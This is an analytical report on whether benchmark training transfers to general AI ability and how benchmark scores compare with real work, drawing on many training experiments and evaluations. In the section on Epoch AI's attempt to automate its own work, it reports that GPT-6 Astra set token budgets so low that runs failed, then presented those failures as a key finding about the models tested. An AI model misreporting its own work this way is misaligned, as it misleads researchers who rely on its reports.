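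*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports much better transfer than the Django study. After training on software-engineering tasks, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 61.4% to 90.5% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and improved on all three mathematics benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B is a general model, whereas most of the models in the Django study came from Qwen2.5-Coder, which already specialised in code and in following instructions. A general model has more to gain from its first serious training in programming, and part of that gain may be learning how to present an answer.

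### Broad and narrow training data

The experiments above add training to a finished model. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model from scratch four times to see what happens when developers narrow the training data towards what benchmarks reward. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, and each run used about 1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

One run used broad data throughout. Another used the same data but changed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments to the model's weights at each stage. The remaining two runs used narrower data for the first half of training and the broad data for the second. For one, Zou and colleagues narrowed the data by keeping a random tenth of the samples and repeating each ten times. For the other, a language model rewrote the samples in simpler, more common words and converted programs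 to JavaScript.

Zou and colleagues compared the four models' weights. For each weight matrix, they calculated an exponent, α, that summarises its structure. Researchers often associate values between 2 and 6 with good training. At the end of training, 78.6% of the matrices were in this range with broad data, 81.3% with repeated data and 77.2% with rewritten data. Zou and colleagues conclude that a model can recover from repetition, while a loss of variety leaves lasting traces, which they find are clearer in individual layers.

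This is weak evidence that training for benchmarks harms general ability. The gap between broad and rewritten data is 1.4 points, whereas changing only the learning-rate schedule lowered the share to 61.2%. None of the narrowed data imitated a benchmark. Zou and colleagues also report no test scores for the four models, so their results don't show whether the traces in the weights made any of them less capable.

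Zou and colleagues do report scores for the released models they compare. AndesVL-4B slightly beats Qwen3-VL-4B at reading documents, scoring 96 to 95.3 on DocVQA. But on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, it scores 27.1 to Qwen3-VL-4B's 51.6. Narrow training data could produce this pattern, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in many other ways.

### Mathematical training and the method of training

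Mathematics is a popular subject for training because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that many were no better at other tasks. Training method was a better predictor of whether the gains transferred than model size or family, so the researchers used two methods to train the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems.

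One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions word by word, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The other copy trained on its own solutions through reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer.

| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
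| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies learned mathematics and got better at science, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning also improved at programming. Supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the other copy's ability to follow instructions, an example of forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities.

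Some of these changes are too large to be changes in reasoning ability. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A model that scored 2.3% probably failed to give a recognisable answer to most of them. The jump in planning from 10.7% to more than 65% is also suspicious, because the original model's score may understate its ability. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index based on relative gains, and this jump contributes nearly nine-tenths of the reinforcement-learning copy's average relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics.

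Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to drift, meaning how far training moves a model from its earlier behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to imitate text it would not have written, whereas reinforcement learning selects among its own attempts. In their tests, the word choices of the copy trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original's. Their measure of internal change fits this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 for the reinforcement learning copy and 38.2 for the fine-tuned copy in the table, although their scores on those tasks were far apart. Drift in what a model writes therefore seems to explain the contrast better than drift in its internal representations, at least as they measured it.

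The Django results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, is the only one of the seven models with more gains than losses outside SWE-bench. But it started from a different model than the rest, so the training method may not be the reason.

Reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting either. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes models trained on general conversation and mathematics one after the other. Training on the second domain lowered performance on the first. Earlier training also limited performance on the second domain, especially when mathematics came first. A model trained on mathematics and then conversation scored 9.6 points lower on conversation than one trained only on conversation. In the opposite order, the shortfall in mathematics was 1.3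 points. A developer who climbs from one benchmark to the next may therefore lose some of the earlier gains or make later ones harder to achieve.

### From games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest cases of far transfer. Models played noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, and training reinforced the winner's moves. The games contained no school mathematics or science, yet Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

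This experiment has better controls than most. Another copy of the model learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model and reached only 39.7%. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain. A fixed opponent was less useful than self-play, because the model learned to exploit the opponent's weaknesses and then stopped improving.

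Liu and colleagues think the model carried habits of reasoning over from the games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. A poker player may compare folding with calling, for example, and a solver may try an equation with n = 0, 1 and 2. The model calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer problems call for it. The habits appeared in both settings, but these counts don't show that they caused the higher scores.

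Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation: the original model probably often failed to take its turn properly, and any practice at games would have fixed this. In a dice game that wasn't part of the training, the original model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.2% of the time. After practising only noughts and crosses, it won 97.6% of the time, exactly as often as the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model. Because noughts and crosses teaches little about dice, better strategy is a less likely explanation.

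Models that had already had instruction or reasoning training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.4. Self-play seems to provide much of the same improvement as ordinary post-training, plus a little more.

### From one kind of agent work to another

The strongest recent results come from larger models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of requirements the model met (0.25 for 3 of 12), but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

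Partial credit matters because this type of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task, all 8 attempts will fail 43% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model would learn nothing from those attempts. With partial credit, an attempt that meets ten requirements still scores higher than one that meets six.

The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. On SWE-Marathon, which tests building complete systems that take hours to build, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Four of the six benchmarks came out after Surge AI, the researchers' company, had collected the training tasks,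 so the company couldn't have chosen the tasks to match those benchmarks.

Each of the trained model's scores comes from a single run. The gains on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Marathon are each small enough to be due to chance, though the results together are very unlikely to be. Surge AI supplies training tasks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they transfer.

Mehta and colleagues argue that the model already had most of the technical knowledge and learned to finish its work. Before the training, half of its failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After the training, it put them where the instructions said. It also got better at checking its work. When it had to write a decompressor and had no compressed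 files to test it on, it wrote a compressor first.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, which involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. After training, it wrote shorter code changes that more closely resembled the reference solutions, and it ran formal tests nearly twice as often.

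This is far transfer in a fairly large model, and the contingent account does not easily explain it. A company like the invented Birch gains nothing in coding from practice with spreadsheets. The reason for the gain is less certain. Ritchie and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, hypothesise that long tasks with many dependent steps taught the model to keep track of goals and check results. They did not train a comparison copy on short office tasks, so any training with tools might have had a similar effect.

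DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that doesn't sell such tasks, found similar transfer between more closely related tasks. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it applied reinforcement learning to one version of its model using only computer-generated agent tasks. That version improved substantially on three outside benchmarks for tool use.

### Why training transfers or interferes

At each step, training makes small changes to a model's weights that reduce its error on the current task. The same changes may raise or lower its error on another task. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, estimate the effect with a standard approximation:

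change in error on task B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size. The gradient g_A lists how sensitive the error on task A is to each weight, and g_B does the same for task B. The product g_A · g_B is found by multiplying the two sensitivities for each weight and adding up the results.

Suppose that a model has only two weights, that the gradient for coding is (2, 1) and that η is 0.1. If the gradient for mathematics is (1, 2), the dot product of the two gradients is 4, and a step of coding practice lowers the error in mathematics by 0.4. If the mathematics gradient is (−1, 2), the product is 0 and coding practice has no effect on mathematics. If it is (−2, 1), the product is −3 and the error in mathematics rises by 0.3. Every product is positive at Alder and zero at Birch, while real models show all three cases.

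The way tasks are presented can affect how well a model learns them together. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, created text and image versions of training tasks with identical logic. They compared models trained on one task at a time with a model trained on all the tasks together. Training on all the tasks together lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images. The tasks' gradients also conflicted more often in the image version.

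Transfer can also be asymmetric. When Yang and colleagues trained small models on one of six domains at a time, training on tables improved performance on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, but the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. Yet *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on almost any other domain improves mathematical reasoning, while logic and puzzles gain very little from training on other domains.

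One plausible reason is that language models have read a great deal of mathematics before this training starts, so practice in reasoning helps them use an ability they already have more reliably. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research by Yue and colleagues that supports this view, finding that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1 of 10 attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 50. If training raises its success rate to 7 in 10, its benchmark score rises sharply even though it could already solve the problem.

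Drawing out existing ability can raise scores in many domains at once, so it can look like the growth of a general ability. But this improvement should stop once the model reliably does everything it is already capable of. Improvement from learning to present answers properly ends even sooner. Habits such as checking its work may keep improving a model's scores for longer, because they help it succeed at tasks on which it would otherwise always make some mistake. None of the experiments above measures how much each of these contributes. Giving the original model hundreds of attempts at every test problem would help, because if training only draws out existing ability, the trained model should solve few problems that the original never solves.

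### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, since few researchers can afford to train larger ones. Their results may not hold for frontier models. Unrelated tasks probably compete more for the same weights in a small model than in a large one. The leading companies also train on many domains together, so their products are less likely to show the damage caused by training on one narrow task. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the improvement of leading models across many different benchmarks is better evidence of general progress than a SWE-bench score is.

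Transfer could also look weaker in larger models. A frontier model has already learned to follow instructions, present answers and reason at length, so it has less to gain from training in these basic skills, which helped Qwen3-4B-Base so much. *daVinci-Env* fits this pattern, since the same training method added 29 points on HumanEval for a 32-billion-parameter model but only 9 for a 72-billion-parameter model.

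The gains of Kimi K2.7 Code and Qwen3.5-122B suggest that large models can still transfer a good deal of what they learn. But these two experiments differ from the Django study in method, tasks and tests as well as model size. Finding out how much size matters would require training small, medium and very large models on the same tasks. Until someone does that, both the failures of small models and the large gains they make when they start with little practice are a poor guide to what the leading companies' training achieves.

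### A threshold in the variety of tasks

Narrow training may fail to transfer only because it lacks variety. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare current reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a separate model for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on so much varied text that it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. They expect reinforcement learning to produce similarly flexible models once developers train models in thousands of diverse simulated environments.

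Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. They calculate that reinforcement learning on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would require roughly 10,000 years of such work. They propose getting the tasks by having models rebuild existing software, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it would benefit if others adopted this idea.

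If they are right, the deep and contingent accounts could each be true at different times. The practice Birch bought for one domain would at first not help the others, but after some point each purchase would help with everything. Epoch AI considers it entirely possible that leading systems have already passed such a point, but treats the question as open.

Several experiments show that varied training helps. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models of three sizes to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 environments, and each increase in the number of environments improved their scores on unfamiliar tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 artificial problems of four types and another on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The first copy did better on mathematics, which neither had practised.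 Yang and colleagues found that, in every domain they tested, training on an even mix of six domains beat training on any one of them, though the mix always included the domain being tested.

A threshold is a stronger claim, that transfer stays low for a while and then rises sharply. No curve in these studies has that shape. In *EnvFactory* the gains got smaller, although the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before. Zhu and colleagues drew on a pool of 200 visual environments and found that scores went up and down as they added more types. A selection of 30, chosen to cover many abilities with little conflict, could do better than the whole pool. But they kept the total amount of training fixed. With 12,000 attempts, a model gets 400 per type with 30 types and only 60 with 200. The prediction by Barnett and colleagues assumes a large increase in both variety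 and total practice, so this result is stronger evidence against adding types carelessly than against their prediction. All of these experiments are also far smaller than the scale at which they expect transfer to rise sharply.

What counts as variety also matters. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building environments with new rules, such as different tools or different consequences for the same action. Ten thousand bug reports from the same repositories would add many tasks but hardly any new rules. By this standard, a series of increasingly hard coding benchmarks might never reach the threshold, even if there is one.

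The Surge AI experiments are hard to interpret because Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi K2.7 Code had already been through their developers' own training. Training on only 363 office tasks improved a model's programming, which seems to show that transfer doesn't require enormous variety. But if the earlier training had taken the models past a threshold of variety, a few hundred more tasks in any domain might well help in all of them. A developer could check this by taking versions of one model trained in 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, training each on the same office tasks, and then testing their programming. If there is a threshold, the office tasks should barely improve programming in the versions trained in few kinds of environment and improve it a great deal in those trained in more. If transfer grows smoothly with variety, each version should gain somewhat more than the one before.

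## Benchmark scores compared with real work

Training experiments can show that practice on one benchmark raises the score on another, but both are still tests. Their designers choose tasks that fit a standard format, supply the necessary information and decide in advance what counts as success, whereas clients and employers often do none of these things. If climbing benchmarks builds general ability, models with higher scores should also do better at work that nobody designed as a test.

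### Code that passes its tests

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

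The tools have changed so much that the trial is now mainly of historical interest. When METR tried to repeat it, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. In early 2026, METR thought AI was probably saving developers time, but it could not measure how much.

SWE-bench Verified accepts any change that passes its hidden tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the official code, also want code that others can read and build on. In a later study comparing these standards, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were real submissions. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

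Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for their strictness. Suppose a model passes the tests on 50 of 100 issues, and maintainers would merge 18 of its changes. Its adjusted merge rate is 18% / 0.68, or about 26%, which is roughly half its test score of 50%. On average, METR's adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores.

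Test scores can also be too low. OpenAI points out that the tests in these benchmarks are often based on one fix and may reject a different fix that works equally well. METR looked for such cases among 27 issues and found one, so correcting for it barely changed the result.

The models in the study had only one attempt, though, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could prevent many of the rejections, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

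The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes are better evidence about narrowness than the size of the gap. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 63, but the maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be substantially worse. Models with similar test scores can therefore differ in the parts of programming that the tests don't measure, which fits the contingent account.

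METR reports that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't measure. That could be transfer, or Anthropic could have trained for code quality directly. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The evidence that usable code improved more slowly than the scores is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that the scores overstated how much usable code models wrote.

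### Freelance projects and office work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) extends the comparison to 44 occupations. Professionals supply tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compare a model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham said GDPval was close to saturated. He also stressed how self-contained its tasks are, since the model gets the documents it needs and usually hands back a single document. Burnham thinks high scores show that people can delegate such tasks, which matches his own experience with written reports. He thinks it would have been foolish to expect the scores to predict the automation of whole jobs.

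AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index. It consists of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations, audio and web apps, each already completed by a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human evaluators judge that a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models also had better scaffolds than the earlier ones, so not all of the increase can be credited to the models themselves.

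Both benchmarks draw on paid work and use human judges, so the large difference in scores probably comes from the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks require documents, while most projects in the Remote Labor Index require images, video or other media. Burnham says failures on the index have tended to be dramatic. One model asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. A model can evidently write a good report without being able to draw a simple picture, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the deep account.

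*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work than the Remote Labor Index. It has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 fields, which over 250 experts helped to develop. A task may involve simulating how plastic fills a mould, finding genetic variants in sequencing data or calculating legal fees from a billing register. A program compares the result with a hidden reference. Agents fully completed, on average, less than 1% of the hardest tasks.

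The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* has newer results for a public set of 147 tasks. It lists each agent's pass rate and its average score, which includes partial credit. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 38.2% of the tasks and averaged 63.2%. If passed tasks earn full credit, it averaged about 40% on the tasks it failed (38.2 + 0.40 × 61.8 ≈ 63). The same calculation for three groups of tasks gives the following results.

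| Tasks | Passed | Score with partial credit | Average credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest group | 53.7% | 83.9% | 65% |
| Middle group | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38% |
| Hardest group | 15.8% | 33.9% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 often completed most of the work on the easiest tasks but still failed, so fixing its last few mistakes might raise the pass rate a lot. On the hardest tasks, it usually failed long before the end, so greater care alone would not be enough.

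Newer models do better still. On a revised set of 122 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%, according to Snorkel AI, though these scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original tasks. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models improved much less on the professional work in the original *Agents' Last Exam* than on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from 0.2% to 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI. On *Agents' Last Exam*, they went from 20.5% to 34.2%, and some of that gain may be due to a change of scaffold.

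The two collections of paid work also rank models differently. Fable 5 automated about two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, but passed slightly fewer tasks on *Agents' Last Exam*, 25.7% compared with 26.6%. Snorkel AI warns that it may not have received the full version of Fable 5, so this reversal is weak evidence of separate abilities. Results also depend on the scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.7 passing 21.1% of the tasks with one scaffold and 13.5% with another.

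### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to its newsletter. It judged the results on each task against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

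Epoch AI would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it tested so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Any researcher who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the rest of it was good. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the 65% consists largely of the easier requirements. The models were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into feasible experiments.

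In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest values on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

These tests exaggerate the gap in one respect. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. If the organisation keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score may stay well below 100% while AI takes over a growing share of the job. Similar selection lowers launch scores on new benchmarks. The results also come from a single research organisation with unusual work, and could be quite different at an insurer or a hospital.

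### Missing context

Employees learn many things about their workplace that aren't in any task description. A programmer knows which old customers have special terms, and a designer knows which charts the director disliked last month. A model that fails because it lacks this kind of information may still have all the skill the task requires.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes or migrating customers. Each company has its own rules, which the agent has to work out from the existing code. Fable 5.1 did best, resolving 38.8%. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 has passed about 93% of a large set of SWE-bench Verified tasks. But the private tasks often involve several connected services, so they may be harder, and ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Private code also removes any advantage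 a model gets from having seen a public project in training.

Several of Snorkel AI's other benchmarks deliberately scatter the relevant facts. In one, an agent has to make insurance decisions from incomplete evidence in different places, and the best model succeeds 30.5% of the time. In another, which uses reports from factory floors, engineers and suppliers, the best result is 27.8%. Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models still need such data. Still, its results suggest that finding and combining information is harder for models than using documents already gathered for them.

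Giving a model more information doesn't always help. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a chart crammed with detail, while a human designer made a simple one. The examples contained the standard, but the model either didn't infer it or couldn't follow it. A company could test whether an agent lacks information or ability by giving one agent the usual task description and another a full written account of the relevant rules and preferences. If the second agent does much better, the first lacked information. If both fail, the model more likely lacks the ability.

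### Unreliable success

A benchmark score averages results over many tasks, but a user usually cares about the result in front of them. Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues counted only questions that a model got right every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

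If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would not lower its score. But if it has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each try, it will get a question right five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). This is only an illustration, because the actual test also varied the questions, but it shows how rare errors can add up to noticeable inconsistency. Models evidently fail some questions that they can answer on another try or in another form.

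Users can work around a known weakness by doing those tasks themselves. Scattered errors are harder to work around because someone has to check everything. If a model drafts 100 customer letters and three contain serious mistakes, a person may have to read all 100. The time saved then depends on how quickly that person can spot a mistake, which accuracy scores don't measure.

Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that some model had already got wrong, so 86% probably understates how consistent models are on easy questions in general. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. Poor vision could also be one reason models do so badly on the image-heavy projects in the Remote Labor Index. If so, those failures have less to do with judgment or professional knowledge than they appear to.

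### Work that benchmarks don't cover

Developers publish scores for a fairly narrow range of work. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 15 most popular, ten tested mathematics at least in part and three tested coding. Benchmarks presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning mostly covered science and technical subjects, especially mathematics. So a model could improve on nearly all the popular benchmarks without becoming better at negotiating a lease or planning a hospital's rota.

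The less popular benchmarks don't fill this gap very well. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the 231 benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, so they are of little use for comparing models from different companies.

Sun and colleagues tried to represent the whole economy, using the US government's list of occupations to choose their benchmark's fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider such broad coverage a mistake. They argue that many ordinary tasks already can't justify the price of a top model. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and finance.

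That is a sensible choice for tracking AI's commercial value, but less so for detecting transfer, because developers are most likely to buy training tasks in valuable areas. If models got better at planning hospital rotas without being trained to do it, that would be stronger evidence for the deep account than if they got better at finance.

However, companies may still train models on work that no public benchmark covers. Burnham notes that coding agents are useful for many tasks that don't look much like the public benchmarks, and he thinks part of the reason may be that companies train on many more tasks than outsiders see. Good performance on tasks the benchmarks don't cover can therefore come from transfer or from undisclosed training.

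### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, high benchmark scores have come with success at real work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-open problems and later scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. Unlike the answer to an ordinary test question, the solution to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data, so contamination can't explain a valid proof.

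The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

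OpenAI's AI has also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the Lean version. People still have a role in this checking, because a computer can confirm that each step follows from the last but not that the formal statement correctly expresses the original problem.

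These results are strong evidence against the view that high scores in mathematics reflect only memorised answers or test-taking tricks. A benchmark question usually has a short answer, such as a number, and its author knows that someone can find it. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether an approach will work, and may have to prove many intermediate results. Models that had improved at benchmark questions also became able to do this kind of work.

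### Why mathematics is different

Automatic checking helps in training as well as in use. A developer can give a model a formal statement, let it try thousands of proofs and reward those that the computer accepts. Nobody has to write a solution first, so even unsolved problems can serve as practice. Training a model to design clear charts, by contrast, requires people to judge the charts or an automatic scoring system that may be wrong.

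Checking also makes unreliability matter much less. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The computer can discard the failed attempts, and a valid proof is as good as one from a system that never fails. An accountant whose work was right 1% of the time would be useless, because finding the correct set of accounts would take as much effort as preparing it.

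A mathematical problem also contains nearly all the necessary context, so solving it doesn't depend on knowing what a client said in a meeting. A proof doesn't have to match a company's style either. Mathematicians may prefer a short, illuminating proof, but an extremely long one still proves the result. Three of the causes of the gap between scores and usefulness in other fields are therefore weak or absent in mathematics.

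Exactly specified software tasks share some of these advantages. Models have rebuilt large programs in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where they can compare their program's output with the original's any number of times. Maintainers' standards for readable code are harder to write tests for, and many of the changes in METR's study did not meet them.

Whether the proofs count as far transfer depends on how one measures distance. The benchmarks and the open problems share a subject and many methods, so in that sense the models have applied a familiar skill to much harder problems. But moving from questions with known answers to problems that experts had failed to solve for decades is a large step, and in Chollet's terms it goes well beyond local generalization. This is probably best described as broad generalization within mathematics. It would be far transfer if the same training had also made the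 models better at, say, resolving a dispute between two suppliers, but the proofs can't show that.

It is also unclear how original the models' ideas are. In August 2026, a few months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch AI reported an impression that mathematicians saw AI's insights so far as the sort that people regularly have. A model could still solve a famous problem by combining enough of these insights and following each one further than a person would. That would be very valuable research, but it would be stronger evidence of persistence and broad knowledge than of a new kind of creativity.

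GPT-6 Astra's success in mathematics hasn't brought equal success in software engineering, even though the two fields are closely related. The Epoch Capabilities Index scores them separately. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx overall but consider it bad at software engineering. The differences on the Epoch index are only a few points, however, and Astra is still excellent at programming by any earlier standard.

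### Usefulness and narrowness

A gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is not in itself evidence of narrow skills. Suppose the month-end accounts at the invented accountant's office require 50 correct decisions, and one mistake spoils the result. A model that makes each decision correctly 97% of the time will finish the accounts without a mistake in 22% of months. At 99% accuracy it will do so in 61% of months, and at 99.9% in 95%. A developer like Alder, whose work raises one shared ability, could make steady progress for years before its model became a dependable accountant. The same need for near-perfect accuracy could delay useful work in every occupation at once.

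People may also fail to notice real progress because the tasks they give a model are too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who only asks for recipes and short emails would see no benefit from the newer model, even if its higher scores reflected a large gain in general ability.

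Economic statistics are even harder to interpret. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer GPQA's science questions to have much larger effects on the economy. Burnham replies that the enormous investment in AI and AI companies' growing revenue are real effects, and that benchmark progress gave some warning of them. Both can be right, because productivity also depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work. According to Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

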